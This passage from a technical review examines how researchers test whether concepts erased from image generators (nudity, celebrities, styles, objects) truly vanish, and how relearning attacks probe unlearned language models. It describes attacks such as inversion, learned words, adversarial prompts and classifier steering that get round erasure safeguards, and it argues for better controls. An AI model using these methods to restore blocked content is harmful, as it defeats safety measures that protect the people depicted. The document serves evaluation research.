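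Comparing scores across the two studies more closely than this is risky. Against MACE, a prompt with an unmodified parachute picture succeeded 72% of the time in Liu and colleagues' study, while REFORGE's optimised picture succeeded 11% of the time. The studies may have used different amounts of noise or different copies of the erased model.

### M-ErasureBench

The third study supplies pictures less directly. *M-ErasureBench*, from December 2025, tests erased models with prompts, learned words and inverted starting noise. It covers ESD, UCE and Receler. Receler adds small trained layers and makes them more resistant to adversarial prompts. The concepts are ten everyday classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. The original model generated 150 pictures of each class, which served as the supplied images.

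The study's measure is the concept reproduction rate (CRR):

$$\mathrm{CRR} = \frac{\text{outputs in which the detector finds the erased concept}}{\text{all outputs}} \times 100\%$$

The detector, GroundingDINO, looks for objects named in a text prompt. The measure, despite its name, is an attack success rate, so it doesn't separate residual knowledge from reproduction of the input.

| What the erased model receives | ESD | UCE | Receler |
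|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial prompt | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Word learned on the erased model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Word learned on the original model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Noise inverted on the erased model, empty prompt | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |
| Noise inverted on the original model, empty prompt | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |

The researchers conclude that current methods disrupt the link between text and images without fully removing the concept. Inverted noise gives the highest rates, but these rates are the weakest evidence of residual knowledge, because even a dog generator can rebuild churches from inverted noise.

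#### Inversion on the erased model and on a stand-in

In the first latent setting, which the study calls white-box, the erased network computes the noise from the supplied picture and then generates an image from that noise. The setting is fairly clean because the picture is the only possible outside source of the concept. However, copying is easy because the same network runs in both directions.

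In the second, black-box setting, a stand-in model computes the noise and the erased model only generates the image. This represents an attacker who can't read the erased model's weights. The stand-in is the original Stable Diffusion v1.4, which still has the airplane concept, so it adds a second source of knowledge alongside the picture.

The second setting also creates a mismatch, since the noise fits the stand-in and not the erased model. The fall in ESD's rate from 92.9% to 57.3% could mean that the edit removed some knowledge of the concept, or equally that the ESD model now predicts noise a little differently for every picture. Inverting pictures of a class that ESD hadn't erased would show which explanation is better.

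UCE's rate hardly changes between the two settings. UCE edits how the network processes text, so with an empty prompt the edited model should behave almost like the original, and noise from one model works in the other.

The study also tried Stable Diffusion v1.5 as the stand-in, with rates of 89.9% for ESD, 78.1% for UCE and 90.5% for Receler. The researchers write that a stand-in from a different version consistently does better than one from the same version, but for UCE it did worse (78.1% compared with 95.2%).

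#### The detector's score on the supplied pictures

The most useful figure for judging these results is the original model's score of 96.1% in the table for ordinary prompts. The supplied images are the pictures that model generated, so the detector finds the concept in 96.1% of the input images.

After inversion on the erased models with an empty prompt, the concept is detected in 92.9% to 94.9% of the outputs. These rates are no higher than the rate for the input images, so copying the inputs accurately would be enough to produce them.

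The results for single classes also suggest that the score rises with how recognisable the supplied pictures are. The detector accepted the fewest supplied pictures for frogs, birds, airplanes and ships (92% to 95%), and these four classes also had the lowest rates after inversion on the UCE and Receler models.

#### Adding a prompt to the noise

Prompts reduce the rates, even when they don't name the concept. On the erased models, the single word "image" lowered the rate to between 71% and 77%. Guidance has no effect with an empty prompt, but with any word it takes effect and moves the output away from the supplied picture. So when prompting with the concept's name lowers ESD's rate to 57.5%, only part of that drop comes from erasure.

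For UCE, naming the concept left the rate at 91.2%, well above the 74.7% for "image", even though UCE was supposed to suppress that name. UCE replaces the name's meaning with a substitute. If the substitute is close to an empty prompt, guidance would do little and the picture would come through almost unchanged, which could explain the high rate.

#### Removing the concept from the latent

The same study proposes a defence called IRECE. At one sampling step, it finds the part of the latent that corresponds to the concept and replaces it with random noise. With inverted noise and an empty prompt, IRECE cut the rate from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD, from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler and from 94.9% to about 54% for UCE.

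This is almost an inpainting test. Many of the successes evidently depended on the part of the latent that showed the concept, which is consistent with copying. The remaining detections are harder to interpret, because the model may have redrawn the airplane from residual knowledge, or the noise may have failed to cover part of it, such as a wing.

### Testing the input before the attack

The simplest baseline is the classifier's score on the supplied image itself. An attack that scores no higher than this could be pure copying. A much higher score would show that something was added, but it could have come from the optimisation, a helper network or the erased model's residual knowledge.

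A second check encodes the picture, decodes it immediately without the denoising network, and runs the classifier again. Like the first check, it takes seconds. Compression may blur brushstrokes or a distant face, so this score is a better estimate of how well a perfect copy would do.

| Baseline | RECALL | REFORGE | M-ErasureBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the supplied picture | Not reported | 100%, by selection | 96.1%, listed as the original model's score |
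| Classifier after encoding and decoding | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Unmodified picture through the erased model | Reported | Not reported | Does not apply |
| Classifier on the optimised picture | Not reported | Not reported | Does not apply |
| Prompt alone | Reported | Reported | Reported |

REFORGE's figure is 100% because Zou and colleagues discarded any reference picture in which they couldn't detect the concept. That was sensible for an attack, but it also guarantees that a faithful copy of the reference would have counted as a success. RECALL omitted this check, which would have involved only four pictures.

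The classifier's score on the optimised picture matters too, because the optimisation in both attacks moves the picture closer to the reference and may put the parachute back. If the classifier recognises the parachute in the optimised picture, the erased model again only has to preserve it.

Even a clear gain over all these baselines wouldn't establish residual knowledge, because optimisation may help the picture survive the noise without using any knowledge left in the erased model. The evaluator would still need a concept-free control to rule this out.

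### Knowledge from encoders and adapters

RECALL and REFORGE pass the picture through Stable Diffusion's own image encoder, which mainly compresses and knows little about the subject. Other systems use an encoder that recognises content, such as CLIP's, and an adapter that feeds its output to the generator. In a simplified form, each cross-attention layer then computes

$$h = \mathrm{Attn}(Q,\,W_K c,\,W_V c) + s\,\mathrm{Attn}(Q,\,W'_K f(x),\,W'_V f(x))$$

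The first term handles the prompt $c$, as before. In the second, $f(x)$ is the encoder's description of the supplied picture $x$, the adapter provides the matrices $W'_K$ and $W'_V$, and $s$ sets the term's strength. UCE edits $W_K$ and $W_V$, which appear only in the first term, so the edit doesn't apply to the second.

The encoder was trained on captioned pictures, possibly including many of Taylor Swift, so it may recognise her in a poor photograph and pass on features it associates with her in general. The adapter was trained to turn such features into pictures, usually while attached to a generator that could still draw her. The output might therefore be a better likeness than the photograph, with details the photograph doesn't show, even if the erased model's own weights held nothing about her.

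The best control is to vary the generator and the adapter separately. The evaluator attaches the same adapter to the erased model and to a concept-free control, then repeats the test on both with an adapter and encoder trained without the concept. If the success rate depends on the adapter but not on the generator, the knowledge came from outside the erased model. A simpler check is to supply photographs of people whom neither the generator nor the adapter could have learned. If the adapter reproduces their faces as reliably as Taylor Swift's, the test mostly measures how well the adapter transmits a face.

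Stand-in models need the same scrutiny. REFORGE uses its stand-in's attention map for the concept's name to choose where to concentrate changes to the image, so knowledge of the concept influences the image before the erased model receives it. Replacing this map with a uniform one would show how much it contributes.

### Newer generators

All three studies rely on early versions of Stable Diffusion. RECALL's newest targets are versions 2.0 and 2.1, both erased with UCE:

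| Generator | Nudity | Van Gogh's style | Church | Parachute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 70.4% | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 68.3% | 100% | 94% | 98% |

Liu and colleagues take these results as evidence that RECALL works on more advanced generators. But the table gives no scores for the prompt or the unmodified picture alone. On version 1.4, those two conditions already reached 98% for Van Gogh and 90% for parachutes against UCE, so the attack may contribute little to the high scores on the newer versions.

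REFORGE dates from 2026 but uses Stable Diffusion 1.4. Deng and colleagues' audit of SDXL and Xiang and colleagues' test on PixArt use newer generators, but neither supplies a reference picture in this way. Results from early Stable Diffusion may not carry over to generators built to take pictures as input, because those have more trained parts through which a concept could enter.

### Whether the cause matters to a deployer

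A company that runs an image service could argue that the cause doesn't matter, because a service that returns a forbidden picture when a user uploads an image is unsafe either way. REFORGE targets services that accept uploads, and *M-ErasureBench* identifies image editing and personalised generation as the ordinary uses in which erased concepts could return.

This reply is right about the service as a whole. A safety test of a service should include uploaded images and count harmful outputs regardless of their origin.

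But the reply doesn't help the company decide what to do. A stronger erasure method might help if the concept came from knowledge left in the model. If the concept came from the uploaded image, more erasure would only damage the model, and the company would need to check uploads and outputs instead.

Another problem with the reply is that some forbidden outputs are worse than others. Someone who uploads a clothed photograph and gets a nude has gained something harmful, but getting back a nude photograph they had uploaded themselves would gain them very little. An editing service has to preserve most of what people upload, so a test that penalises it for returning an uploaded picture is partly penalising something the service needs to do.

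The detector's score on the uploads would also help here. Zou and colleagues' detectors recognised the concept in every reference picture, so a filter built on them would have blocked those pictures at upload. REFORGE submits an altered version instead. If the filter catches that version too, the company has an easy defence. If the filter misses it and the output still contains the forbidden concept, the attack is more serious, and it is more plausible that the erased model supplied part of the concept.

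## Whether outputs go beyond the supplied images

An evaluator can test the input to see how much of the concept it already contains, and compare the output with the input to see whether the model added anything.

A close copy of the supplied picture is weak evidence that a generator retains knowledge of the concept, since a generator trained on dog faces can reproduce a picture of a church, and a network with random weights can reproduce Taylor Swift's face. Finding many starting noises that produce the same picture doesn't strengthen the evidence, because only the inputs vary. A picture of the concept other than those the evaluator supplied would be much better evidence.

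### Measuring the distance from the input

Xiang and colleagues use three measures to compare an output with its target picture. They first pass the target through the image encoder and decoder so that blur from compression doesn't count as a difference.

LPIPS runs both pictures through an image-recognition network and compares the features at each position:

$$d(x,y)=\sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\|\,w_l\odot\big(f^{\,l}_{hw}(x)-f^{\,l}_{hw}(y)\big)\big\|_2^2$$

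Here $f^{\,l}_{hw}$ is the normalised output of layer $l$ at position $(h,w)$, $H_l W_l$ is the number of positions, and the weights $w_l$ come from human judgments of similarity. Because LPIPS compares matching positions, it rates a mirrored photograph as fairly different from the original, although mirroring adds no new content.

DINOv2 is a network, trained without labels, that converts a picture into a vector. The similarity score is the cosine between the two pictures' vectors, so a higher value means a closer match. The score depends more on content than on position, so two photographs of different churches may score as quite similar. DreamSim, whose distances for the untrained network appeared earlier, also responds to layout and pose.

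A copy detector would suit this purpose well, but Xiang and colleagues don't use one. Copy detectors such as SSCD are trained to match a picture with cropped, mirrored or recoloured versions of itself, and to separate it from other pictures of the same subject. They can still miss a partial copy, such as a parachute copied from the supplied image into a new sky.

None of these measures shows whether the output contains the concept. Static is far from every supplied photograph, and so is a picture of a different woman. The evaluator has to consider the distance together with the concept detector's result.

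### High detection at small and large distances

The untrained network provides a real example of high detection at a small distance. These are its results for 50 pictures of Taylor Swift:

| Inversion method | Detected as Taylor Swift | LPIPS distance | DreamSim distance | DINOv2 similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TINA | 88% | 0.245 | 0.140 | 0.730 |
| TINA with changed initialisation | 60% | 0.484 | 0.256 | 0.588 |
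| TINA+ | 0% | 0.749 | 0.625 | 0.400 |

In the first row, the detector detects her in most of the outputs, which closely resemble the supplied pictures. In this case, we know that copying is the reason for both.

Now suppose an erased model also scored 88%, but at a DreamSim distance of 0.6, about as far from the targets as the failed outputs in the last row. The detector would be recognising Taylor Swift in pictures that look little like the ones the evaluator supplied, which copying the whole picture couldn't explain. The likeness might come from the model's weights, but the input could also have carried her features without the picture's layout, as a learned word or an adapter can.

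The middle row shows that distance alone is not enough to identify new content. Changing the initialisation nearly doubled the LPIPS distance, and the detector still accepted 60% of the outputs, but the untrained network had returned damaged copies rather than drawing her in a new pose. Damage increases the distance just as new content does. An evaluator should therefore check what has changed in the distant outputs, by eye or with separate measures of pose and background.

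Xiang and colleagues report these distances only for the untrained network, so they give none for the Taylor Swift attack on STEREO, which succeeded 94% of the time. Their descriptions suggest that distance would be small. They write that TINA+ "closely reconstructs the target-specific visual content" in their Van Gogh and tench examples, and they treat this closeness as a success.

Separate averages for detection and distance would also be misleading, because the detected outputs could be the close copies and the distant ones could be failures. A better score counts the outputs that pass both tests. For $N$ outputs $y_j$ and supplied pictures $x_i$, it is

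$$e=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\,y_j\text{ shows the concept}\,\big]\;\mathbf{1}\big[\min_i d(y_j,x_i)>\tau\big]$$

The minimum distance matters when the attack uses many pictures, since an output could copy any of them. The evaluator can choose the threshold $\tau$ by measuring how far apart independent photographs of the same concept usually are. Running the same score on a control would then show how many of the "new" pictures are only damaged copies.

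Suppose two erased models both score 80% on detection, but 4% of the first model's outputs pass both tests, compared with 60% of the second's. The usual attack success rate would be the same for both models, although the second has far more outputs that need explaining.

### What would count as going beyond the input

A large distance leaves open what the model added, and some additions are better evidence than others.

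A test that supplies only a front view of a celebrity and asks for her profile needs a comparison, because any competent generator can produce a plausible profile from a front view. The evaluator could repeat the test with photographs of strangers and check whether the celebrity's profile is more accurate than theirs. This requires no second generator, but the strangers should resemble her in age and appearance so that their faces aren't harder to generate for other reasons.

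Applying a style to a new scene is weaker evidence of recovered knowledge. A supplied Van Gogh shows the brushwork and palette, and the model has to apply them to a skyscraper or a motorway. The generator in *Opt-In Art* learned to do this from a few paintings, with almost no earlier exposure to art. An erased model would have to do better than such a control to show that it was drawing on more than the supplied images.

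Hidden parts of an object can provide a more specific test. If a photograph shows only the bell of a French horn, the model has to generate the valves and tubing without a reference. A model that retains knowledge of French horns might arrange these parts correctly, while one that was never trained on them might produce trumpet valves instead. Image generators often get such details wrong, so a failure by the erased model is little evidence that the knowledge is gone unless the original model passes the same test.

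Variety across samples is easier to measure. The evaluator holds the supplied picture fixed, draws fresh random noise several times, and computes the average distance between the successful outputs. This doesn't work when the attack supplies inverted noise to a deterministic sampler, because each noise gives only one picture. The variety also has to be in the concept itself, since new backgrounds behind the same copied object would raise the average too.

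An output may also match a picture in the original training data while being unlike anything the evaluator supplied. That would be unusually strong evidence of residual knowledge, because an exact match is very unlikely to occur by chance. Evaluators with access to the training data could search it for the nearest match to each output.

### Learned words and new scenes

Concept inversion is the best-known attack whose outputs go beyond the supplied pictures, and one of the oldest. Pham and colleagues published it in 2023, and it appeared at ICLR 2024. They ran textual inversion on erased models, using a few pictures of each concept, mostly from an image search.

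The attack used 6 pictures for an art style, 25 for a celebrity and 30 for an object. Generation started from ordinary random noise. A single word has to work for every random starting point, so the outputs can't be copies of one picture in the way that reconstructions from inverted noise can.

These are the averages over seven methods for suppressing a concept:

| Concept type | Concept's name in the prompt | Learned word in the prompt |
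|---|---|---|
| Ten objects | 9.9% detected | 57.9% detected |
| Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie | 8.2% detected | 67.1% detected |
| Art styles | 1.31 out of 5 | 3.7 out of 5 |

Fifty participants judged art style by comparing each generated image with five real works. They rated images made from learned words higher than images the original model made from the artist's name. For objects, the learned word scored higher than the original model in 14 of the 70 combinations of object and method. The supplied images evidently contributed something, even if it was only a more precise description than the name. A fairer upper bound would be the original model's results with a word learned on it from the same images.

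#### A method for teaching

Pham and colleagues argue that erasure had only remapped the concepts to new embeddings. But textual inversion is a method for teaching a frozen model new concepts. With a few photographs of a particular toy, it enables the model to draw that toy on a beach or in a painting. Drawing a concept in new scenes therefore doesn't by itself show that the concept was already in the model.

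Pham and colleagues saw this problem, so they tried textual inversion on concepts that a generator had never learned. In addition to the missing handwritten digit test described earlier, they taught Stable Diffusion v1.4 four film characters and searched for each one in LAION-5B, a public collection of captioned pictures. Sonic and Miles Morales appeared there many times, Gwen Stacy rarely, and Spider-Man 2099 not at all. Textual inversion worked much worse for the last two.

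These were the right checks, but the paper shows the results only as example pictures, so there is no rate to subtract from the 57.9% and 67.1%. The film characters are also an imperfect test. Spider-Man 2099 wears a variant of a costume that must have appeared in thousands of the model's training pictures, and getting the details wrong is different from being unable to draw the figure at all.

Erased models reuse learned words about as well as the original model, as measured by CLIP scores, but this comparison can't separate recovery from teaching. The original model would presumably also do well with a toy it had never seen. Scores for a concept that neither model had learned before the attack would have shown how much teaching alone achieves.

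#### Moving a word between models

Pham and colleagues also learned words for Van Gogh's style on erased models and then used them in the original model, which produced images in his style. They present this as further evidence of remapping. If the style is still in the same place in an erased model as in the original, a word learned on the erased model should work in the original too.

However, a word that described the style from scratch would probably also transfer. The two models share most of their weights, and a description of swirling brushstrokes would have much the same effect in both. The original model can also generate Van Gogh's style, so even a rough description might be enough to produce it there.

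Testing the word on a generator that never learned the style would be more informative. If the word still produced the style, it would have to contain most of the style itself. If it failed, it probably relied on something still in the erased model, provided that the two generators interpret embeddings similarly. Separately trained generators may not, so the evaluator would have to check this with words for concepts that both have learned.

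*M-ErasureBench* reports results for the opposite direction: words learned on the original model worked less than half as often on erased models as words learned on those erased models. A learned word therefore depends heavily on the network it was learned on, and doesn't contain a complete description of an airplane that any network can use.

### What later scores imply

In 2025, Lu and colleagues ran textual inversion on their own erased models, with 100 pictures and 3,000 optimisation steps. The scores range from 71.2% to 0.6%. The last column below takes UCE's score as a reference and lowers it in proportion to each model's accuracy on unrelated concepts, as a rough guide to what general damage alone would do:

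| Erasure method | Learned word | Unrelated concepts | Expected from general damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 71.2% | 75.0% | – |
| ESD-x | 65.9% | 71.3% | 68% |
| RECE | 58.2% | 71.7% | 68% |
| ESD-u | 31.8% | 70.4% | 67% |
| STEREO | 6.3% | 52.8% | 50% |
| Task vectors | 6.2% | 60.4% | 57% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 52.2% | 50% |

Every model received the same kind of help, so the variation in results across models is further evidence that a learned word can't encode a whole church by itself. General damage to the models explains only part of this variation. ESD-x and ESD-u generate unrelated concepts about equally well, yet the learned word works twice as often on ESD-x.

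A low score in this column could mean that the model retains little of the concept, or that the edit made it hard to teach the model any new word. The column therefore may not reliably rank how much of the concept each model retains, even though it seems to show UCE keeping most of it and gradient ascent almost none. Lu and colleagues come close to reading it as such a ranking when they say that gradient ascent, task vectors and STEREO "exhibit thorough removal".

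Pham and colleagues' results include a clear example of such a failure. Negative prompting, one of their seven methods, leaves the weights unchanged. It replaces the no-prompt prediction in the guidance formula with the prediction for the forbidden concept, so that guidance pushes away from that concept. The model therefore keeps all its knowledge, but standard textual inversion couldn't recover it. When the researchers included the guidance in the optimisation, the learned words succeeded 76.2% of the time for objects, so the earlier failure had come from the attack.

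Something similar may have happened with gradient ascent. Its CLIP score was 22.7 with the learned word and 24.3 with the concept's ordinary name. After 3,000 steps, the learned word still matched the concept less well than the name did, which looks more like a failed optimisation than clear evidence that the knowledge was absent. The evaluator could test this by teaching each erased model an unrelated new object. If gradient ascent also prevented the model from learning a toy robot, its 0.6% result would be weak evidence about whether the model still had knowledge of churches.

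The settings affect the scores too. According to their appendix, Pham and colleagues erased objects with ESD-u, and they recovered them 60.1% of the time. The later study's rate for ESD-u was 31.8%. It used more pictures and more steps but a learning rate ten times lower. The objects and the erasure details also differed slightly, so it isn't clear which difference lowered the score.

Lu and colleagues don't report a textual inversion score for the original model or for one that never learned the concepts. Without a score for the latter, we can't even be sure that a lower score means better erasure. If textual inversion could teach a model that never learned the concepts to draw these objects 30% of the time, the ideal score for an erased model would be 30%. UCE's 71.2% would then be 41 points too high, and gradient ascent's 0.6% would be a sign that the edit actively blocks the concept.

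#### Learned words and inverted noise on the same models

Xiang and colleagues compared concept inversion with TINA+ on two erasure methods. Each cell gives the success rate for the learned word, then for TINA+:

| Erasure method | Van Gogh's style | Nudity | Tench |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 8% / 60% | 74.7% / 86.4% | 40% / 64% |
| STEREO | 4% / 46% | 16.9% / 97.5% | 2% / 66% |

They interpret the gap as visual knowledge that remains after erasure has made the concept harder to reach through text. This is possible, and the negative-prompting example shows that a model can keep knowledge that its text prompts no longer reach. But the two attacks also give the model different amounts of information. TINA+ supplies a separate full-size noise array for every picture the model has to return, while the learned word has to produce tenches from random noise. Copying would therefore also produce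 the gap seen on STEREO, where TINA+, which could simply return its input, did well and the learned word mostly failed.

### Testing on held-out facts

To avoid teaching a language model the answers they test, Deeb and Roger never supply those answers. As described earlier, they randomly split the facts that the model should have lost into a retraining set, $T$, and a test set, $V$.

They define complete removal with a counterfactual. Suppose that the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948. After perfect unlearning, the model's weights shouldn't differ in any predictable way. In symbols, for original weights $\theta$, unlearning method $U$ and correct answer $Y$,

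$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big)=0$$

Accuracy on $V$ is a practical estimate of whether the weights still carry information about the answers. A high score means they do, while a score near chance suggests they probably don't.

The design works because unlearning may have trained the model to suppress a topic in general. Training on $T$ can undo that suppression for the whole topic without revealing anything about $V$. The researchers used four kinds of question, including ones about the years of historical events and the birthdays of invented people. Each dataset had 628 questions for retraining and 157 for testing.

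The 88% mentioned earlier is a recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on $V$ after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy on $V$ after the same retraining. For knowledge from the model's original training, the rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods, as long as the unlearning did little damage elsewhere.

The recovery rate doesn't correct for guessing, which would give a score of about 25% on these four-option questions. If the original model scored 80%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 70%. Subtracting 25 points from both scores lowers the recovery rate to 83%, which is still high.

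The results were different for the birthdays, which the researchers invented and taught to the model by fine-tuning before unlearning. The recovery rate stayed high for one unlearning method but was below 35% for the other two. If the original model scored close to 100%, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of about 25%, so these two methods had left little for the attack to find. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuned knowledge is superficial and easy to reverse, which supports the earlier concern about testing image erasure on invented concepts.

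They also retrained a model that had never encountered any of the birthdays, a control that image studies usually lack. Its best score was 31.2%, slightly above chance, but this could be luck because they picked the best result over several learning rates and training lengths. Training on $T$ therefore taught the model almost nothing about $V$.

In a harder test, they built a model that hid some birthdays but still answered questions about others. They stored the birthdays in the first half of the network's layers and trained only the second half to hide them, so the knowledge was certainly still there. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays was 35% after unlearning and 83% after retraining on $T$.

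A low score still can't prove removal. Deeb and Roger point out that a method might hide each fact in a different part of the network, so revealing some facts wouldn't necessarily reveal the rest. Because the design requires independent facts, they also doubt that it would work for a skill such as programming, where practice on some problems helps with others.

### Held-out concepts for image generators

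In a direct translation to images, the evaluator would erase 50 celebrities from a generator at once, fine-tune the erased model on named photographs of 40 of them, and then prompt it with the names of the other ten. The photographs wouldn't include those ten faces, so a recognisable likeness couldn't be a copy. The model would also find a likeness almost impossible to guess, since a name reveals very little about the shape of a face.

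This is a stricter test than asking for a new pose, because the evaluator supplies no picture of the person. The ten faces would have to be independent of the other 40, which rules out siblings and anyone likely to appear in the background of the training photographs. A control model that had never learned the 50 people should go through the same fine-tuning. Generating hundreds of pictures per person would add little certainty, because the effective sample would still be ten people.

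An evaluator could also hold out an object, for example by erasing churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and tenches together, fine-tuning on three of them and testing the fourth. A model would learn almost nothing about parachutes from pictures of fish, but fine-tuning on churches and then testing chapels would test little more than the ability to generalise. Styles are harder to hold out because Monet's paintings reveal something about Renoir's.

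A limited search turned up no study from 2025 or 2026 that does this with an image generator. *UNO* and *Erased or Dormant?* both fine-tune on the erased concept and then test for the same concept, so the model may simply have relearned it.

The closest parallel is *Unstable Unlearning* (2024), which reports that erased concepts can return after fine-tuning on seemingly unrelated pictures. In one example, a model with the concept of cars erased produced a car when prompted for an airplane, a concept it was supposed to keep. Models erased with ESD, UCE, MACE and SDD were all vulnerable on at least one task, while three other methods seemed robust. If the fine-tuning pictures contained no cars, the model can't have copied the car from them.

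The same study found that with ESD the problem became sharply worse as more concepts were erased together. This makes it harder to adapt Deeb and Roger's design to image generators, because the design needs many erased concepts. A held-out test after erasing 50 celebrities might reveal knowledge that the same method would have removed if it had erased only one.

Work on image classifiers shows why the held-out part matters. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) describes an attack called PRA that restores a forgotten class from a few pictures, and presents this as a critical vulnerability in unlearned models. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) reports that PRA also worked on classifiers retrained from scratch without the class, raising their accuracy on it from 0% to about 66% on CIFAR-10 and 85% on TinyImageNet, two collections of small photographs. These classifiers had no earlier knowledge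 of the class to recover, so the improvement must have come from the supplied pictures. Recognising a class is easier than generating images of it, but it would be the same mistake to attribute a generator's outputs to retained knowledge if they came from the supplied images.

*Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) comes closer to a held-out test, using a language model that can read images. It retrains the unlearned model on 20% of the forgotten visual data, and the model's accuracy on questions about the forgotten material then rises only from 29.3% to 30.6%. If most of those questions concern the other 80%, this is good evidence against easily recovered hidden knowledge. But the model answers questions and doesn't generate images, so the result can't be applied to Stable Diffusion.

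Research on text continues to refine the design. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) explicitly includes the control that fine-tuning on harmless data shouldn't bring back the target in a model retrained without it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) still uses Deeb and Roger's test, but saves each model at many stages of unlearning and compares versions with nearly the same accuracy before the attack. Image researchers could similarly compare weaker and stronger edits that leave the same accuracy on unrelated concepts. The gap between UCE and gradient ascent would then be easier to interpret, because one model would no longer be a much worse generator than the other.

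## Tests that supply no picture of the concept

An erased model can't copy a picture of a church that it was never given. Tests that use only words, random noise or signals from other networks therefore avoid the main weakness of tests that use inversion or reference images. A classifier or the original model may still supply the concept, so these tests need controls too.

### Adding noise during generation

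The noise test from Lu and colleagues supplies the least information about the concept. The evaluator gives the erased model an ordinary prompt for the concept, such as churches, and adds extra random noise at every denoising step. If the edit only steers generation away from churches, the added noise may let it drift back.

The test changes the DDIM step to

$$z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_{t-1}}\;\hat{z}_0 + \sqrt{\big|1-\bar{\alpha}_{t-1}-\eta\,\sigma_t^2\big|}\;\epsilon_\theta + \eta\,\sigma_t\,\epsilon$$

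Here $\hat{z}_0$ is the network's current estimate of the clean latent, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the noise it predicts, $\epsilon$ is fresh random noise and $\sigma_t$ is the usual amount of fresh noise at that step. Setting $\eta$ to 0 gives the deterministic sampler, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary random sampling. The researchers go up to 1.85. If the two noise terms are unrelated and each has a variance of 1, their total variance (as long as the expression inside the bars is positive) is

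$$1-\bar{\alpha}_{t-1}+\eta(\eta-1)\,\sigma_t^2$$

When $\eta$ is above 1, the latent is therefore noisier than the network expects, which is presumably why pictures became too noisy above 1.85.

The appendix also sketches a proof that extra noise gives an erased model some chance of drawing the concept. But the proof assumes that the model still responds to the concept in some latents, which is what the test is meant to determine. "Some chance" also shows little, because Gaussian noise can in principle produce any latent, including that of a finished church. The evidence therefore has to come from the measured rates.

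#### Picking the best of 24

The evaluator tries six values of $\eta$ at each of four noise scales, which gives 24 images per prompt. CLIP picks the image that best matches the concept's name, and only that image goes to the classifier. A model that occasionally draws a church from an ordinary prompt could do well on this test even if the added noise did nothing.

As with RECALL's repeated attempts, the ceiling for the success rate is $1-(1-p)^{24}$, where $p$ is the average rate for a single image. This is a ceiling because it assumes that every prompt is equally easy and that CLIP always picks a successful image when there is one. The third column below applies the formula to the detection rates for ordinary prompts:

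| Erasure method | Ordinary prompt | Ceiling for the best of 24 | Noise test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 59% | 30.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 21% | 27.7% |
| UCE | 4.4% | 66% | 21.9% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 62% | 13.0% |
| Task vectors | 2.2% | 41% | 11.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 13% | 2.67% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 0% | 1.1% |

Only ESD-u and STEREO score above their ceilings, and neither does so convincingly. A true success rate of 1.3% for ordinary prompts, instead of the measured 1.0%, would explain ESD-u's score, and a rate of about one in 2,000 would explain STEREO's. Picking the best image could therefore account for every score in the last column.

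The real chance baseline is probably lower than the ceiling. UCE's successes with ordinary prompts might all come from one or two easy concepts, and extra tries would then help little with the others. An evaluator should measure the baseline by generating 24 ordinary images per prompt, each from new starting noise, and using CLIP to select the best in the same way.

Lu and colleagues compare their test with two standard samplers that add the usual amount of noise. Those samplers reached 13% to 14% for ESD-u, about 20% for ESD-x and 17% to 18% for UCE. The paper doesn't state whether CLIP also picked those images from 24. If it did, the extra noise added about 14 points for ESD-u but only 4 or 5 for UCE. If each score came from single images, CLIP's selection could explain the whole difference.

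Shi and colleagues ran the noise test on 67 erased models, with a single image per prompt. It succeeded 4% of the time on average, with 9% for objects and 0% for artistic styles. Every prompt and seed in their comparison had failed without the extra noise, so the noise sometimes changed the result, though a new seed might have done the same.

For an evaluator who wants to know whether any knowledge survived, it doesn't matter much whether the noise or the extra tries brought the church back. Choosing one image from 24 adds at most $\log_2 24 \approx 4.6$ bits, far too little to describe a church, so the church came from the weights in either case.

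False detections are a bigger worry, because CLIP also picks out look-alikes. If the classifier mistook one image in 50 for a church, up to 38% of prompts could yield a false success after 24 tries. The low scores for STEREO and gradient ascent suggest that such mistakes are rare, unless those two models draw substitutes that look less like the concept than other models' do. A concept-free control given the same 24 tries would show the actual rate.

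### Short adversarial prompts

UnlearnDiffAtk searches for a few odd tokens that, when added to a prompt, make the erased model draw the concept. A target picture may guide the search, but it can only influence the choice of tokens. Five tokens hold at most 78 bits, which is too little to encode the picture itself.

The tokens might still describe the concept indirectly, like "big striped cat" in the tiger example. A successful attack is therefore fairly good evidence of residual knowledge when the concept is a face, which a short description can't specify, and somewhat weaker evidence when it is a church.

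Lu and colleagues ran the attack on 30 prompts per concept. It succeeded 26.8% of the time against UCE, 21.0% against ESD-x, 16.6% against ESD-u, 10.3% against task vectors, 7.2% against RECE, 6.5% against gradient ascent and 3.7% against STEREO. They list 40 samples per experiment, so if a single success among the 40 counts as a successful attack, these scores need a chance baseline as well.

Against RECE, a learned word brought the concept back 58.2% of the time, compared with 7.2% for a short adversarial prompt. The gap may mean that RECE blocked the short prompts but left the knowledge in place, or that the learned word supplied part of the concept. A short prompt can supply much less, so 7.2% is the safer estimate of what the model retained, though it may well be too low.

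### Steering with a classifier

The NeurIPS version of the study adds a test in which a classifier steers the generation. Lu and colleagues train a small classifier on latents at different noise levels to predict whether a latent contains the concept. At each step, they work out which change to the latent would make the classifier more confident, then move the latent a little in that direction:

$$z_t \leftarrow z_t - s\,\sigma_t\,\nabla_{z_t}\mathcal{L}(z_t, t)$$

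Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the classifier's loss, which is low when the classifier detects the concept. The steering strength is $s$, and $\sigma_t$ scales it to the current noise level.

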